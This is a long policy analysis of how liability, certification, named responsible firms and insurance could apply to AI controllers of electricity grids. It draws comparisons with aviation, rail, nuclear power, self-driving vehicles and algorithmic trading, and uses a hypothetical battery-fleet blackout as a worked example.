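In the United States, the utility's tariff would probably block claims for ordinary negligence, and most states would reject claims against the vendor for purely financial loss. Businesses might recover for ruined materials under strict liability if the court treated the software as a product. Gross negligence could also remove the contractual cap on the vendor's liability in some states, as Delta is trying to show in Georgia. If the aggregator had sold the fleet's capacity to PJM and the fleet started charging during an emergency, the aggregator would owe non-performance charges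 without a lawsuit, but the customers would get none of that money.

### Proving what caused the outage

A claimant who lost power would have to prove a chain of events, and different firms hold the evidence for each link.

| What the claimant must prove | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The batteries switched together | Timed commands and power readings | Aggregator and battery manufacturers |
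| The update made them switch | Both versions of the model, their inputs and the release log | Vendor |
| The switch caused load shedding | Frequency recordings and data on other failures | NESO and network operators |
| Load shedding cut off this customer | Relay and circuit records | Local network operator |
| The power cut caused the damage | Production records, photographs and invoices | Customer |
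| The defendant was careless | Test results, warnings and plans for releasing the update | Vendor and aggregator |

NESO's draft agreement requires the aggregator to keep records of its performance for at least four years after the contract ends. NESO can inspect them, normally with 15 business days' notice. The draft doesn't give customers that right, or specifically mention model versions or the inputs behind each command. A vendor that overwrote its old model every month could destroy the most useful evidence before anyone asked for it.

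When evidence is missing, English courts may draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep relevant information, or view the claimant's evidence more generously, A&O Shearman reports. In *Fairchild*, a 2002 case about workers exposed to asbestos by several employers, it was enough to show that each employer had materially increased the risk of disease. The courts haven't extended that approach beyond personal injury, so it might help an injured patient but probably not a factory.

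If the vendor kept the old and new models and all their inputs, an expert could run the new model on the recorded inputs. This should reproduce the command to charge, which would settle whether the software issued it. But the recorded inputs can't fully show what would have happened without the update, because once the batteries switched to charging, they changed the frequency and perhaps the price. Three seconds later, the recording contains a crisis that the old model might never have caused, so running the old model on it doesn't show what that model would have done that evening.

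The expert therefore has to connect the old model to a simulation of the grid and let its commands change the simulated frequency. The simulation needs assumptions about stored rotational energy, how quickly reserves responded and what other firms' controllers would have done. Small differences matter near the load-shedding threshold. If the lowest simulated frequency is 48.79 Hz instead of 48.82 Hz, many thousands of people could lose power instead of none.

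Suppose the expert runs 1,000 simulations with different plausible assumptions, and the old model avoids load shedding in 620 of them. That 62% is a share of simulations and depends on which assumptions the expert considered plausible, so it does not by itself establish the probability above 50% that English civil courts require. The vendor's expert could choose a slightly different range and get 45%. Neither result would show whether the vendor had been careless.

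A claimant may do better to focus on how the vendor released the update. If it had gone to 1% of the fleet first, the same fault would have switched 4,000 batteries and caused a swing of 24 MW, which the grid would easily have absorbed. The vendor could then have stopped the release. To win on this basis, the claimant would have to show that a careful vendor would have started with a small group, watched it long enough to see the fault and stopped in time. That requires evidence about timing and industry practice, but not an explanation of why the neural network charged the batteries.

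## Approval before use in aviation, rail and nuclear power

In the blackout example, test results and old versions of the model would become available only after the outage, and only if the vendor had kept them. Firms in aviation, rail and nuclear power have to produce this kind of evidence before a safety-critical system goes into service, and an authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. All three sectors designed their procedures for software written by people, and none appears to have a finished procedure for learned software in its most critical functions.

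| | Aviation | Rail | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The aircraft or equipment manufacturer | The manufacturer or railway company putting the train or signalling into service | The company licensed to run the plant |
| Main evidence | A safety assessment, and proof that developers followed an accepted process | A safety case and an independent assessor's report | A safety case covering the whole plant |
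| When the software changes | The manufacturer classifies the change, and the authority approves major ones | The firm making the change decides whether it is significant; if so, an independent body assesses it | The licensee grades the change by its effect on safety and seeks the regulator's agreement for the most serious |
| Who is responsible after approval | The manufacturer must correct unsafe designs; the airline must keep each aircraft airworthy | Train companies and track managers, each for their own part | The licensee |

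### How aviation would approve learned software

A March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much authority people keep. At Level 1, the software informs or advises, and a person takes every action. At Level 2, the software can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 software has full authority, either with someone monitoring it remotely or with nobody involved. EASA (2026) also uses a Level 0 for background analysis with no link to decisions. On this scale, a solar forecast that NESO's engineers consult would be Level 1, and software that schedules thousands of car chargers by itself would be Level 3.

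EASA considers that Levels 1 and 2 do not change accountability, because the person using the system remains accountable for the operation. It has not settled who is accountable at Level 3. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask.

An applicant must define the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, called the operational domain, and then a more detailed version for the learned component. The limits can depend on one another. For example, a camera system that recognises runways might need 1,500 metres of visibility by day but 3,000 metres at night. The training and test data must represent the whole domain, and the applicant must describe what happens when the system isn't performing as expected. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center observe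 in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and propose a standard table for doing so.

EASA calls the evidence about training "learning assurance". The developer must show, with confidence suited to the risk, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer must also show that the model performs well enough on data not used in training and stays reliable when conditions vary. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and checks coming back up the other. EASA draws a W because the developer checks the trained model, then checks it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The second check matters because the conversion often rounds the network's weights, which can change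 its output.

Aviation grades software from A to E by the worst effect of a failure, where A means catastrophic and C means major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload. At first, EASA will limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data to level D. Developers also can't lower the level by combining several items inside the learned component, for example by adding a second neural network to check the first.

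Level C is a sensible place to start. European rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. By the calculation used earlier for battery controllers, showing those rates through operation alone would take 300,000 and 3 billion failure-free hours, respectively.

The 2024 paper covers only models that the developer has frozen before approval. It also excludes reinforcement learning, which is a separate restriction because a developer can freeze a controller trained this way once training ends. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems to a new draft of the concept paper, which was open for comments until 12 August.

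### The European rulemaking proposal

None of this guidance is binding. Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote to match the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, the draft excludes systems that keep learning in service and those whose failure could be catastrophic.

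Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will fit the general specifications into the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned to publish it in 2026, but EASA does not appear to have done so by early December.

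The industry standard that developers would use to comply isn't finished either. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), described a draft that covers only supervised models that don't adapt in service. For aircraft it stops at level C, as EASA does, but for air traffic software it goes one level further than EASA was ready to accept in 2024. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the standard as a draft as of 2 October, with publication planned for 31 December.

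Until the rules are ready, EASA can apply its guidance project by project. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects the first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots they may overrun the runway, followed by traffic detection. Both systems inform a pilot who still flies the aircraft. EASA accepts that developers can't always explain a model fully, and expects them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. This is close to Ofgem's position on energy.

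### The American approach and the limits of certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studies individual applications first, agrees with each applicant what evidence is necessary, and expects to write general standards later. This gives the first applicants an answer sooner, but other firms can't read the agreements and so learn little from them.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its "original safety profile". The main point for grid vendors is that the two regulators both treat a model that changes after approval as a different problem from one that stays fixed. The FAA also places responsibility on the system designer and AI developer,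 "not the AI itself".

The FAA is also paying for research into other kinds of evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a 2026 report led by GE Aerospace, base a safety argument on three "Overarching Properties": the specified behaviour must be what the users need, the system must behave as specified, and anything else in the system must do no unacceptable harm. The last property is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can list what else it has learned. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), in the US transport department's repository, acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

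Approval before use can fail even for conventional software. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and important parts of the FAA did not fully understand the change. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. This is probably the best warning against letting a vendor decide which updates its regulator examines.

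Despite the certificate, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge, most of it as compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Passengers' families can also claim from the airline under the Montreal Convention, which covers international flights. The airline can't avoid liability for roughly the first $200,000 per passenger by proving that it was careful, but it can still seek to recover the money from the manufacturer. People who lose power have no comparable claim against their network operator.

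### Rail

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, replaced separate standards for signalling and for trains in 2023. It uses the same four safety integrity levels as IEC 61508, plus a basic level for software with less effect on safety. It specifies how developers write, test and document the software, and an assessor independent of the development team judges whether they have complied. The assessor's report supports the application for approval, which goes to the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority, or in Britain to the Office of Rail and Road.

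The software that trains a neural network poses a further problem under EN 50716, which is strictest about tools whose output becomes part of the running software. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, are one example. Training software is another, because it produces the network's weights. An assessor can check a compiler by comparing the machine instructions with the original code, but a trained network has no original code to compare. The older signalling standard also marked the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at all four integrity levels, which gave developers little encouragement to try it.

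Automatic train operation is a natural place for a learned controller because one system drives the train and a separate protection system applies the brakes if it goes too fast or too far. The protection system usually has to meet the highest integrity level, while the driving system can meet a much lower one. A neural network that drove the train to save electricity could make it late, but could not take it past a stop signal unless the protection system also failed. This is the same arrangement as a monitor with a fallback controller, and railways have used it for decades.

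Protection systems do fail, though. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted and lost its temporary speed limits, while the signaller's screen still showed them as active. A train then went through a section limited to 30 km/h at about 80 km/h. The system, which contained no learned software, had been in passenger service for six years.

Detecting obstacles without a driver is much harder. Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem with fences, tunnels and platform doors, but a main-line train would have to recognise people and objects on the track. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,400 metres to stop, so its camera would have to recognise a person at that distance. Siemens led a German research project, safe.trAIn, on how to demonstrate the safety of learned obstacle detection for driverless regional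 trains. No authority appears to have accepted a learned system as the only safeguard against obstacles on a main line, and conventional automatic operation is no precedent for doing so.

The EU AI Act applies to aviation and rail indirectly. It changes the EU's aviation law and its rail interoperability directive so that those sectors' own rules take account of the AI requirements (amended text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet those requirements through an authority's approval, whereas a vendor of high-risk grid software will assess its own compliance.

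### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The principles cover existing safety engineering, human factors, system architecture, documentation and management of the AI over its lifetime. The regulators state that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules would go through each country's normal process. A plant that followed all the principles would still need to make its own safety case.

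Later work has been mostly preparatory. At a December 2024 briefing, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators presented proposals for further joint activities (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is a technical report in a series on good practice and doesn't bind national regulators. The American regulator has held a series of workshops on AI. A report on characterising AI, published on the British regulator's website, examines the difficulty of tracing a system's behaviour back to its designers' intentions. None of this work appears to give a licensee a set of tests that a learned safety system could pass.

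Nuclear engineers do have a method for containing a component whose reliability they can't quantify. They assume that it will fail and design the rest of the plant to cope. Suppose a learned controller adjusts a reactor's cooling pumps, and a conventional protection system shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot. The safety case assumes that the controller makes a dangerous mistake once a year, and that the protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands:

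1 per year × 1/10,000 = once in 10,000 years

The licensee has to prove only that the controller makes no more than about one dangerous mistake a year, not that it is extremely reliable. It can check this within a few years by counting shutdowns. If there were ten shutdowns a year, staff would soon notice and could remove the controller. The protection system needs its own sensors, as a battery plant's monitor does. Britain's Sizewell B also backs up its computer-based protection with a second system that contains no software.

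Updates are harder to fit into an approval process. Under US rule 50.59, a licensee can change its plant without prior approval unless the change meets one of eight criteria. One is a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. An engineer can estimate this for a new pump from failure records, but it may be impossible to tell whether retraining a network has raised the likelihood, so the cautious course is to ask the NRC first. A licensee that decides not to ask must record its reasons. A similar requirement would be useful in the European grid code, which leaves owners to judge whether a modification may affect compliance.

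Nuclear law is also unusually clear about who pays. In Britain and most of Europe, the licensee must compensate people for nuclear damage whether or not anyone was careless, and victims can't sue its suppliers instead. Britain's limit on this liability is rising in stages to €1.2 billion, and the licensee must have insurance or other funds to cover it. The licensee can recover compensation from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it, though it can also claim against individuals who intended the harm. A similar rule for power cuts would give customers one defendant that could pay, but it would also protect a careless vendor unless the network operator had negotiated a right to recover from it.

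### Whether type approval would work for electricity

An aviation authority approves an aircraft type once, and the manufacturer then builds hundreds of copies. A single approval is harder to justify for a grid controller, because its behaviour depends on the network around it.

Voltage control is a good example. When a plant changes its reactive power, the effect on voltage is roughly:

change in voltage = change in reactive power / short-circuit capacity

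Short-circuit capacity measures how well the surrounding network resists changes in voltage. A 20 Mvar change in reactive power moves the voltage by about 1% at a connection point with 2,000 MVA of short-circuit capacity, and by 8% at a remote point with 250 MVA. The same action by a controller trained at the first site would therefore have eight times the effect at the second, and the controller could easily overcorrect and start an oscillation. Short-circuit capacity also changes at a single site, for instance when a line is out for maintenance or a nearby gas plant shuts down. A certificate based on tests on one network, or on one day, would therefore be very weak evidence of how the controller would behave under other conditions.

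Like aircraft, inverters and plant controllers are mass-produced types. A manufacturer may sell the same inverter to thousands of solar farms, and certifiers already issue equipment certificates for whole product families. The same aircraft model lands on short runways in snow and long ones in the desert, and the authority approves it for a stated range of conditions. A learned voltage controller could also have an operational domain, such as 500 to 5,000 MVA of short-circuit capacity. The network operator would then only have to check that a site stayed within that range, and a 250 MVA site would be excluded from the start.

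This argument is persuasive for one controller on an otherwise predictable network, but weaker when several controllers share the network, because each responds to voltage changes caused by the others. Two approved models from different vendors might each be stable alone and still oscillate together. Air traffic control can keep aircraft apart, but neighbouring wind farms affect each other electrically unless one is disconnected.

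Railways already deal with local differences of this kind. A signalling supplier can make one safety case for a product, another for a general way of using it, and a third for a particular station with its own track layout, with each later case reusing the earlier evidence. For a learned plant controller, the vendor could obtain type approval for a frozen model, and the plant owner would add a study of the site and its neighbours. An update that stayed within the approved operational domain could go through a shorter review, but the owner would still have to repeat the site study if the model's response to voltage had changed.

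The authority's workload would depend mostly on how often vendors retrain. If 30 vendors each submitted a new version every month, the authority would have 360 applications a year. At 200 hours each, they would take 72,000 hours, or the work of about 45 full-time engineers. A national regulator could afford to employ that many, though it might not find 45 people who understand both neural networks and power systems. Vendors would probably respond by retraining less often, which would be safer in some cases and leave known faults in service for longer in others.

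Type approval fits an aggregator's cloud software least well, because there may be only one copy of it and its effect depends on how many homes have joined. A better model is the way aviation approves changes to services rather than products. EASA's 2024 concept paper explains that when an air traffic service changes its equipment, software, procedures or staff, the authority approves the complete change. The air traffic service assesses whether the result is safe, while firms that supply it with communications or navigation need only show that their own service still behaves as specified.

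Under a similar system for electricity, an aggregator would have to show that an updated fleet still respected its ramp limit and delivered the promised response. NESO would assess how the fleet could affect the whole system, and Ofgem would have to approve the change if the fleet was large enough. A fleet that grew from 40,000 to 400,000 batteries would need a new assessment even if its software had not changed.

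## Named responsible firms in automated driving and algorithmic trading

If Ofgem approved a fleet controller that later failed, the vendor and the aggregator could still blame each other. To prevent similar disputes, Britain's law on self-driving vehicles requires one named firm to take responsibility for each vehicle before it goes into use. EU financial law makes a trading firm responsible for every algorithm it trades with, including any it bought.

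### The firm behind a self-driving vehicle

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this. Each authorised vehicle must at all times have an authorised self-driving entity, a firm with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still meets this test. The firm could be the carmaker or the company that trained the software, and it must be of good repute and good financial standing. Its name is recorded in a public register. Its responsibility continues after the sale, including when a software update causes the vehicle to fail the test.

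Some authorised vehicles will have a user-in-charge, a person on board who can take over. While the vehicle drives itself, this person can't be guilty of an offence arising from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity doesn't cover being drunk in the driver's seat, unpaid tolls or deliberate tampering. It also ends if the vehicle signals the person to take control and they haven't done so by the deadline. The vehicle must allow enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if nobody responds.

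Control-room engineers have no comparable protection. An engineer may be formally in charge of a controller that acts every four seconds, with no rule on how much warning it must give before handing over. A fixed handover period would be useful for scheduling software, but not for a fault that takes frequency to the load-shedding threshold in 2.4 seconds, which a fallback controller has to handle.

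If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as the car stopping in front of a fire engine. The self-driving entity is separately responsible for the software's ability to drive. The same firm can hold both roles.

Both kinds of firm have a duty of candour. A firm commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information that the rules require, unless it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions. The manager it nominated to be responsible for the information may also be guilty, as may a senior manager who connived in the offence. Individuals face up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. The government can also require firms to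 collect safety data, which reduces the incentive that liability law can give a vendor not to look for faults.

The government can order a firm to change its practices, fine it, or make it compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" after a breach of the rules or a traffic infraction. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents, and can demand records and search premises. They will not assign blame, but their reports can include findings from which others might infer it. The government can decide by regulation whether courts may use those reports as evidence.

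Most of this is not yet in force. As of 12 June 2026, the government had not commenced the provisions on the authorisation scheme, the immunity, the candour offences or the inspectors, and it does not appear to have done so since. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists what has started, mainly a permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses that opened on 15 May. Limits on marketing cars as "self-driving" take effect on 7 January 2027.

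Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, under an ordinary private hire licence rather than the permit scheme, with a driver who remains legally responsible throughout. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. A permit there also needs Transport for London's consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a London Assembly committee was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. A network operator should likewise doubt whether a controller's test results from someone else's network will carry over to its own.

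The government's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), also proposed that a vehicle should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Grid control has no equally familiar benchmark. A regulator could compare a learned controller with a well-tuned conventional one, but that is little use for a fleet of 400,000 batteries that no conventional system has ever run.

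### The insurer pays first

Victims of an ordinary British car crash usually have to prove that a driver was careless. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* removes that requirement when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer must pay for injuries and most property damage, even if nobody was at fault. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, though a victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment.

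The policy can exclude this liability only in a few cases, such as when an insured person is hurt after failing to install an update they should have known was safety-critical. After the insurer has settled, section 5 of the 2018 Act lets it recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the software developer. The insurer has two years to start that claim. The two companies therefore argue about the software after the victim has been paid.

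The rule has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves, and the government does not appear to have listed any. The rule is well designed, but there is no record of claims to judge it by.

Germany instead holds the keeper of a car, normally its owner, liable for injuries and damage even when not at fault, and requires insurance that the victim can claim on directly. Legislators kept this rule when they allowed driverless vehicles in 2021. They also required the keeper to appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The liability limits for automated driving are double the usual ones, at €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property.

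The German approach works for cars because the keeper chooses the vehicle and insures it anyway. It would suit home batteries poorly, because the keeper would be a household that does not know what the aggregator's software is doing. For a fleet of batteries, the British approach of naming a firm that controls the software makes more sense.

### What EU law requires of trading firms

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires a firm that uses a trading algorithm to have effective controls and to tell its regulator that it uses one. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018. No one authorises the algorithm itself, whereas the British government will authorise self-driving cars.

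| Stage | What the trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before use or a substantial update | Test the algorithm away from the live market, and have a person designated by senior management approve it |
| First use | Set limits in advance, for example on the number of products traded and the value of orders |
| Every order | Block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and cap the number of messages sent |
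| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event |
| Emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Assess its own systems, run stress tests and write a validation report |

The stress tests include running the system with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. For the annual assessment, the Dutch financial regulator, AFM, provides a form on which firms grade themselves on each article as "good", "pass" or "insufficient".

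A trading firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements, and must know enough about the product to do so. The vendor has no direct duty under the regulation. A network operator is in a similar position under its licence, but the trading rules specify in far more detail what the firm must do with software it didn't write.

### Knight Capital

The best-known example of what the rules are meant to prevent happened at Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, on the morning of 1 August 2012. The firm was using new code in the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. That server still ran an old function. Years earlier, Knight had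 moved the part that stopped this function once an order was complete, and it had never retested the function.

The server kept sending orders, and within 45 minutes the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders, according to the order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

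Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up at a steady rate, pressing a working stop button after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. But Knight's staff didn't know what was wrong, and at one point they made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it and is allowed to do so without waiting for approval.

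The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards, in its first case under a 2010 rule on market access. The fine was under 3% of what Knight had already lost. Because a trading firm that makes a mistake usually bears most of the loss, the regulator can leave much to self-assessment. Self-assessment would deserve less trust from an aggregator, which would bear very little of the loss if it blacked out a city. Even in trading, self-assessment can fail, as Knight had a strong financial incentive to check its servers but didn't.

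### Similar duties in power trading

The EU brought these ideas into electricity and gas markets when *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) amended REMIT, its law against market abuse in wholesale energy. Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* notes that the new Article 5a follows Article 17 of MiFID II. Firms that trade energy by algorithm need resilient systems, trading limits and safeguards against erroneous orders. They must also notify their national regulator and ACER, as ACER's *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (2024) explains. The amendment has nothing as detailed as the financial regulation's testing rules, and it doesn't apply in Great Britain, which kept its own version of the original REMIT.

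The algorithmic trading duties cover orders to trade, not the operation of equipment. The legislative proposal published by EU Monitor defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines "individual parameters of orders to trade", such as price, quantity or timing. This definition covers a neural network when it offers 50 MW for sale at six o'clock, but not when it tells the batteries to discharge.

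Safely stopping a trading system can create an imbalance in the physical system. Suppose an aggregator's software plans to sell 200 MWh and has sold 80 MWh when staff notice a fault and cancel every remaining order. If the batteries still follow the original schedule, they deliver 120 MWh that nobody bought.

Cancelling orders is also a much simpler emergency measure than stopping a fleet. Cancelling an order only removes it from the market, whereas a fleet has to ramp down gradually, as it would when handing over to fallback controllers. Engineers would have to test the fleet's stop function as carefully as the controller itself.

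### An authorised control entity for grids

A grid version of Britain's automated driving law would make one named firm, an "authorised control entity", responsible for each learned controller that could change power flows by more than a set amount. No government appears to have proposed this. The threshold could be 300 MW, measured from full discharge to full charge to include a battery's whole range.

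| Automated driving | Equivalent for a battery fleet | What Britain has or plans |
|---|---|---|
| A self-driving entity for each vehicle | A control entity for each model, on a public register | No role for a vendor that only licenses its software |
| Authorised places and circumstances | Maximum fleet size, swing and ramp | No numerical limits for fleets yet |
| An operator that responds during journeys | A staffed desk that can ramp the fleet down | The load control licence, in part |
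| An offence of withholding safety information | The same offence, covering test results and model versions | Ofgem's general powers over licensees |
| Inspectors who don't assign blame | Inspectors who can obtain the old and new models | No permanent equivalent for power cuts |

The hardest choice is which firm to name. It should probably be the one that can both change the model and stop it. A vendor that hosts the model and sends the commands would qualify. An aggregator that runs the software under licence could be the control entity only if its contract gave it the vendor's test results, notice of every update and the right to refuse updates. Without those terms, it would be promising something it can't check. A vendor that refused them would have to become the control entity itself or lose the sale, which would correct some of the imbalance in today's contracts.

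If one firm were named as responsible, the regulator would know whom to call during an incident and victims would know whom to claim against. This would not excuse the other firms. A small vendor might be unable to show good financial standing, which would reduce competition. That is a real drawback, but a firm that can't pay for a modest accident shouldn't be the only one answerable for a 2 GW fleet.

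### What the insurer would pay after an outage

In the hypothetical British outage described earlier, a faulty update caused losses of £21.2 million, of which £1.2 million was property damage. Under a rule like the one for cars, the control entity's insurer would pay that £1.2 million without waiting for proof of carelessness. Customers would need to show only that the fleet helped cause the outage and that the outage damaged their property.

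If the aggregator was the control entity and a court held the vendor 75% responsible, the insurer could recover £900,000 from the vendor. The £400,000 cap in the software contract shouldn't prevent this, because under the 2018 Act the insurer takes over the victims' claim, and the victims never agreed to a cap. If neither firm had been careless, the insurer would probably bear the full amount, which would fall on the customers without the rule.

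The rule would also simplify the case of five fleets that each add 480 MW to a swing. Since partial causation is enough, every fleet's insurer would be liable, and the insurers could divide the bill in proportion to the megawatts each fleet added. Customers wouldn't have to work out which fleet pushed the system past its limit.

The people and businesses that lost power would still bear the other £20 million, as they do now. A government could go further and order a flat payment to everyone disconnected. At £10 each for 1.1 million customers, this would cost £11 million, and suppliers could credit it to bills without requiring claims. The driving law's power to compensate for inconvenience alone is a precedent, though it depends on a breach or a traffic infraction.

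### Whether any insurer could afford it

Insurance works well for cars because crashes mostly happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers a million cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a £48,000 crash. It expects 100 crashes a year, costing £4.8 million. A year with 130 would be extremely unusual and would still cost only £6.2 million.

A national blackout is a single event. If Britain lost 30 GW for 12 hours, the cost at the usual value of £23,575 per MWh would be:

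30,000 MW × 12 h × £23,575 = £8.5 billion

No aggregator could buy that much cover. But the insurer-pays-first rule would apply only to injury and property damage. If these made up the same share of the total as in the smaller outage, just under 6%, the bill would be about £480 million. The true share could well be higher, because food spoils and medical equipment runs out of battery power in a long blackout. For comparison, Britain's limit on nuclear operators' liability is rising to €1.2 billion, and operators have to arrange cover for it.

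The difficulty is the price. With a 1% chance of such a blackout each year, the expected cost is again £4.8 million, the same as for the million cars. The insurer would pay nothing in most years and £480 million in one. If it had to set aside the whole sum, and its investors wanted an 8% return on that money, the premium would be:

£4.8 million + 8% × £480 million = £43 million a year

That is nine times the expected loss. Spread over the 12 GW of flexible demand that the government wants by 2030, it comes to £3.60 per kW, or about £11 a year for a 3 kW battery. An insurer with many unrelated risks could charge less, since it would be unlikely to need all its reserves in the same year. But if twenty aggregators each bought £480 million of cover separately, they could pay for the same reserve many times over, even though only one national blackout can happen at a time.

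A shared pool would avoid most of that duplication. Britain has had one for terrorism since 1993, when insurers set up Pool Re with a Treasury guarantee after bombings in London led reinsurers to withdraw. In a similar pool for the grid, each control entity's own insurer could pay the first £20 million or so of a loss, the pool the next few hundred million, and the government anything above that.

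The first layer matters most for safety because an insurer with £20 million of its own money at risk would probably ask about ramp limits and staged updates. Without that stake it would have no reason to ask, and a flat-rate pool would make careful firms subsidise careless ones. The insurer's right to recover from the vendor would help with small outages but not large ones, because a vendor with £50 million in assets can't repay £480 million. Insurers and taxpayers would bear the shortfall instead of the people whose property was damaged.

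The correlation objection therefore rules out private insurance for the whole cost of a blackout. Private insurers could still cover injuries and property damage after smaller outages, with a public guarantee for the rest. Motor insurers will face a milder version of the same correlation problem when thousands of cars run identical software. The cars would meet the triggering conditions at different times, so insurers will usually have some warning and the government could suspend the authorisation after the first few crashes, whereas a battery fleet can do all its damage before anyone has read the first alarm.
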